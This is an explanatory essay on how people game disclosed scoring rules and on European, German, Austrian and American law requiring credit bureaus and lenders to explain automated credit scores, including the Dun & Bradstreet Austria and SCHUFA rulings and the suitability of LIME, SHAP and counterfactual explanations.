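The results are also hard to apply to real lending. The rules used at most three features, so that participants could read them on a small screen, and phone use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in income. Even without gaming, a rule that weak reduces error by only about 1% compared with paying everyone the same amount. A lender with a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose to gaming. On the other hand, participants saw the complete rule, which is much more than a refused applicant learns from LIME or a single counterfactual. No group received a partial explanation of this kind,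 so the experiment can't show how much gaming one would cause.

Before requiring a lender to publish its rule, a regulator might want to know how much this would increase the rule's error, since publication can't be undone. Björkegren and colleagues' model can estimate the increase from how people respond to payments for single behaviours, without revealing the rule. For the resistant rule, it predicted a 9.8% increase in error, close to the actual 9.3%. But it greatly overestimated the effect of gaming on the more vulnerable ordinary rule, predicting an error of $7.78 after disclosure when the actual error was $4.64.

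### What secrecy costs the decision-maker

Secret rules were the most accurate in Kenya, but secrecy can also make decisions worse. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) compare the prediction error of a rule designed to withstand gaming when applicants know the rule and when they have to guess it. They call the difference the "price of opacity". They give a condition under which it is above zero, meaning that secrecy increases error, and recommend transparency in that case.

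Suppose the example lender uses the limit of 8 but keeps it secret, and applicants hear from friends that the limit is 10. The applicants with debts of 9 and 10 think they already qualify, so they hide nothing and the lender refuses them. If the rumour says 6, the same two applicants give up because they think they would have to hide more than 2, and the lender refuses them. The applicants with debts of 7 and 8 hide debt unnecessarily. Either rumour leads to two wrong decisions out of fifteen, while publishing the limit would have led to none, so the price of opacity is 13 percentage points.

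If applicants had no idea that debt mattered and hid none of it, a secret limit of 10 would produce no errors and no burden. The effect of secrecy depends on what applicants believe about the rule, which the lender may not know.

The Kenyan participants who had to guess the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, but this did little harm to accuracy. The ordinary rule's error was $3.78 when people were guessing, compared with $3.66 in weeks when nobody had a reason to change their behaviour. But the experiment gave participants little chance to learn, because once someone had seen the rule for a characteristic, the researchers never asked that person to guess it again. A lender's customers, by contrast, can share what they learn for months. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a swindler who studied a lender's approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards,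 then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

Many companies therefore combine secrecy with regular retraining, which adjusts the rule after people have changed their behaviour. People then react to the new rule, and the process may never settle. In one simulation, which Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how much harm gaming can do, the retrained rule kept switching between high and low weight on the feature easiest to change. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did almost as well as the resistant rule after about four rounds and then got worse. When the rule was predicting intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than no retraining.

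While the rules were secret, the resistant rule was at least as accurate as the ordinary one, and it would lose less accuracy if people learned how it worked. Its main expense is measuring how easily people can change each behaviour, which took months of payments in Kenya. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond. The correlation between these predictions and the measurements from Kenya was only 0.30. Even so, in simulations, a rule based on the predictions was much better than the ordinary rule at predicting income, though no better at predicting intelligence.

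A lender can also disclose part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how vague to be, within limits set by a regulator, and examines when openness would be in the decision-maker's own interest. Vagueness can discourage gaming if applicants dislike risk, because they won't spend much on a change that may not count. But it also discourages applicants from paying off debt when they can't tell whether that would earn them the loan.

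## Credit bureaus in court: the right to an explanation against trade secrecy

In the European Union, a company that scores people cannot decide alone how much of its scoring rule to disclose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit bureaus, which sell scores to lenders, shops and phone companies, have long argued that their formulas are trade secrets.

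The leading ruling on how much credit bureaus must explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

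The credit bureau had sent CK a score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to this information, her credit standing was very good. Yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay even €10 a month.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the bureau had broken the GDPR. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce that decision, but the city refused, saying the bureau had already disclosed enough information, although the bureau had added nothing since the ruling. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help it determine exactly what the bureau had to disclose.

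The expert thought CK needed at least the personal data the bureau had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which it treats different values alike. With these, she could recalculate her score. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the bureau had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the bureau had told the truth. The list would directly test the explanation's fidelity, since a false formula would fail to reproduce the scores, but it would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to copy the model.

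The Vienna court put its questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022 and got its answers three years later.

### What the bureau had to explain

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can tell which of their data it used. The court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how the company used the data. The duty applies even if the company's model is complicated.

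The judges derived these requirements from the purpose of the right. People who don't know the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively, so the explanation has to be good enough to support a challenge.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step fails this test because it is not concise and intelligible. The expert's list would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself, even if it was complete. The judges did not forbid companies from also providing a formula, but noted that companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

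In paragraph 62, the judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, but the judges didn't require counterfactuals or guarantee that one would be enough.

The judges also addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and the refusal. If the operator had received a different profile from the one she saw, she was entitled to see that one too, and the bureau had to explain why the two results differed. A faithful explanation of the good score would have been useless to her, because that score had not led to the refusal.

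### Showing the secret to a judge

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case. A bureau that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

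The judgment leaves open the possibility that a scoring formula is a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Many formulas probably qualify, but a bureau can no longer settle the matter by asserting that its own does.

Under this arrangement, a judge who has the formula could compare the explanation with the model, which the recipient of a LIME or counterfactual explanation cannot do. The judge would need technical help, though, and the Vienna court needed an expert even to decide what to ask for. The process also takes time, as more than five years passed between the ruling that the bureau had broken the law and the judgment on what it must explain.

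Bureaus can reply that others already examine their models. In conference slides, Blasek (2025) notes that independent experts review the method used by SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, and that the supervisory authority has access to it. Such reviews can establish that a scoring method is statistically sound, but not whether it went wrong in a particular refused customer's case.

### SCHUFA wins four appeals and loses an argument

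SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). Opening a bank account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly involves a credit check.

Four people sued SCHUFA to find out how it had calculated their scores. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that SCHUFA had already sent them their stored data and tables of the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. The tables gave the estimated probability that each person would pay and a risk rating for each type of data.

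In October 2025, the appeal court in Dresden largely agreed with them. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back to be heard again, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that day.

The written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), if a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse by claiming in general terms that this would reveal a protected algorithm. A 2014 ruling by the same court had let bureaus keep both their algorithms and the weights of the input data secret.

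The claimants did not know how SCHUFA weighed each type of data. These types include general details (such as date of birth and number of addresses), past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history. Someone whose recent credit activity was rated poorly could see that rating in the table, but not whether it had ruined their score or hardly affected it.

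The Dresden court must still check whether each score determined a decision, and the federal judges found two parts of the requests too vague. They also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers. Companies receive other scores, which vary by industry. In an example from Blasek's slides, a person with a base score of 99.62% has a score of 9,947 for cooperative banks and 9,988 for mail-order firms. An explanation of the base score might not explain a bank's decision, much as CK's good score did not explain the operator's refusal.

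### No refusal, no explanation

The Federal Court of Justice had to decide when the right begins, because a bureau calculates the score but a bank or shop makes the contract. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), describes how banks used to blame the score when they refused customers, while SCHUFA answered that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the contract depends heavily on it.

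That left open who has to prove that it did. In June 2025, an appeal court in Nuremberg put the burden on the consumer, reasoning that the bureau knows no more than the consumer about how a lender decides (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). This is a fair point, but lenders are the bureau's paying customers, so it can ask them what they did with a score, while a refused applicant has no such relationship with them.

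The federal judges made it much easier for consumers to prove that a score led to a refusal. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score caused it. According to Rijo, the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much of consumers.

The presumption only helps people who have suffered a disadvantage. Someone who merely wants to know how SCHUFA weighs their data has no right to a deeper explanation. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applied the same limit in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit bureau for an explanation. A lower court ruled in his favour because a poor score could lead the company to refuse payment by instalments or invoice. The bureau objected that it shouldn't have to explain a score that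 might have influenced a decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time". The higher court agreed and overturned the ruling because nobody had established that the company had used the score to make a decision about him.

Hubrig argues that this rule turns a right of self-determination into a tool for limiting damage after the event. The objection is strongest for people planning ahead. Someone who hopes for a mortgage next year could use an explanation now, but has to be refused first. But the rule fits the purpose the Court of Justice gave the right, which is to contest a decision, because there is nothing to contest until a decision is made. It also makes copying the model harder, because only refused applicants get explanations.

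### Duties on lenders

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also places duties on lenders. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, consumers can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, give their view and request a review, even if a person makes the final decision. The directive covers loans, so it would not have helped CK with an ordinary phone contract.

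Germany's new provision on scoring took effect the same day, as part of the law that implements the directive. In February, the industry association Bitkom (2026) had welcomed the aim of legal certainty but objected to the draft's complete ban on using address data.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act grants a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. For credit scores, it may therefore add little to the GDPR except when a human takes part in the decision.

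American law requires a more limited explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the official commentary on the rule does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice to the example lender's refused applicant, who has an income of 38 and a debt of 12, could name income and debt without giving the figures that would have been enough for approval.

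The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons from a points-based score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average of all applicants, or with the average of applicants who only just passed. The choice can change the main reason, as in this invented case:

| | Points for income | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 15 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | 30 |
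| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 22 |

Compared with the average for all applicants, the refused applicant is 5 points short on income and 10 on debt, so debt is the main reason for refusal. Income becomes the main reason if the comparison is with applicants who just passed, because the shortfalls are then 10 and 2. For a model that adds up points, SHAP ranks the reasons in the same order as the first comparison if it averages over the same applicants. SHAP's dependence on a reference group is therefore no obstacle under American law, which also lets lenders choose the comparison group.

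### Would a court accept LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual?

European law requires more, because the explanation has to describe what the company did. This requirement is hardest to meet with LIME, because its weights belong to a surrogate rather than to the model. The weights also vary between runs, so the main reason a bureau gives a customer could change from one run to the next, and the bureau would struggle to present either reason as the principle it had applied.

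Many bureaus may not need a surrogate model such as LIME. According to Blasek, people who ask for an explanation learn in broad terms how the calculation works, for instance that it uses logistic regression, but not which items count or how much. A bureau that uses logistic regression can read each item's contribution from the formula. Using LIME could make the explanation less accurate, because LIME can distort the weights of a linear formula, as Garreau and von Luxburg showed.

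SHAP fits the German ruling better, at least for simple models. When a model adds up points, SHAP values show how much each type of data raised or lowered this person's score compared with the average, which is much of what the Federal Court of Justice wants SCHUFA to explain. But when a model's features interact, SHAP can count a feature against an applicant even though it played no part in the decision, as it did with the example lender. An applicant entitled to know which of their data the lender used would then be misled.

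A counterfactual comes from the model's own output, and paragraph 62 comes close to describing one. But it refers to the extent to which variations in the data would have changed the result, which is broader than a single altered profile chosen by the company. "You would have qualified with an income of 40 and a debt of 10" is accurate, short and clear, but the applicant can't tell from it that an income of 60 would have been enough with any debt, or whether the lender also considered the applicant's age.

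A German trial court has already ordered something in between. In the LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the claimant had applied to one bank after another for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and every one refused. She told the court that this made her feel like an outcast, and it awarded her €3,000 in damages. It also ordered the credit bureau to state, for each item of data, what her score would have been without it. If several similar items made no difference one at a time, the bureau had to leave them out together and report the result.

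This order requires more detail than the later federal ruling, which refers to types of data. A rating for "past payment defaults" shows people which part of their record to check. If they can also see what their score would be without each default, they can tell which entry is worth disputing. The method is also easy to check, because a court-appointed expert with access to the model could repeat the calculation.

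It can still miss the reason for a decision. For the example lender's refused applicant, leaving out an item could mean replacing it with the reference applicant's value (an income of 50 or a debt of 8). The lender would still refuse the applicant after either replacement, so the statement would suggest that neither item mattered, when both did. The Bayreuth judges foresaw this problem for similar items. Income and debt are not similar, so the bureau would have to test combinations of different items too.

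### Using an explanation to challenge a decision

How useful an explanation is in court depends on what the person wants to challenge. The simplest complaint is that the data are wrong. The Court of Justice pointed out that people can check their data under a separate part of Article 15, without an explanation of the logic. An explanation helps them see which mistakes affect their score. If a file contains a wrong address and somebody else's unpaid bill, recalculating the score without each error in turn shows which to correct first.

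Claimants find it harder to show that a bureau uses information it shouldn't. The claimant in Bayreuth alleged that the bureau took account of her age, her sex and her neighbours' payment habits. The bureau answered that it used age, sex and address only to identify people, and that it considered the neighbourhood only when it had no other information. A counterfactual that changes only the person's sex would prove such an allegation, but the bureau selects which counterfactual to send, and Hinns and colleagues showed that even an auditor would rarely notice a selective choice. A claimant would do better to ask a specific question, such as what the score would have been for a man with the same file. The court in Bayreuth chose the question itself, so its order obtains answers of this kind.

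Some people accept both the data and the rule but think the result is wrong for them, perhaps because they missed payments during an illness that is now over. No explanation method can establish that, since the illness was not an input to the model. They need the human review that the GDPR provides for, but the Bayreuth judges found that the bureau had no procedure for it.

An explanation of a past decision may also be a poor guide to the next one. The four SCHUFA cases concern letters from 2023, and since spring 2026 SCHUFA has been moving to a new score based on twelve criteria. It presents the new score as more transparent, although vzbv's report already covers complaints that it is hard to understand. If the Dresden court orders an explanation, the claimants may learn why a bank turned them down three years ago but not how to qualify today.

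### What disclosure would cost the bureaus

The bureaus' fear of being copied is reasonable, especially if their formulas are simple. Suppose a bureau subtracts a fixed number of points for each recent credit card application. One customer learns from her letter that her score would be 12 points higher without her four applications, and another learns that his would be 6 points higher without his two. Anyone who reads these letters can work out that each application lowers the score by 3 points. A consumer group or a competitor that collected letters from enough refused customers could reconstruct most of the formula. An explanation by type of data would reveal less than the item-by-item statement that the Bayreuth court ordered, because each type combines several items.

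Anyone who copied SCHUFA's formula would still lack part of its business, which is selling access to records that companies supply about nearly every adult in Germany. The formula is of little use to a lender without those records.

The risk of gaming depends on the kind of data. People can't easily fake a long credit history, and paying bills to avoid defaults improves a score without gaming it. They can more easily postpone a credit card application until after a loan comes through, which may have no bearing on whether they will repay. The Kenyan experiment measured the effect of disclosing a complete formula, but a letter about one past refusal reveals much less. The bureaus could make a stronger case for secrecy by showing the judge which items customers could manipulate and how much accuracy the score would lose if they did. The Court of Justice's procedure lets them present that evidence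 without making it public.
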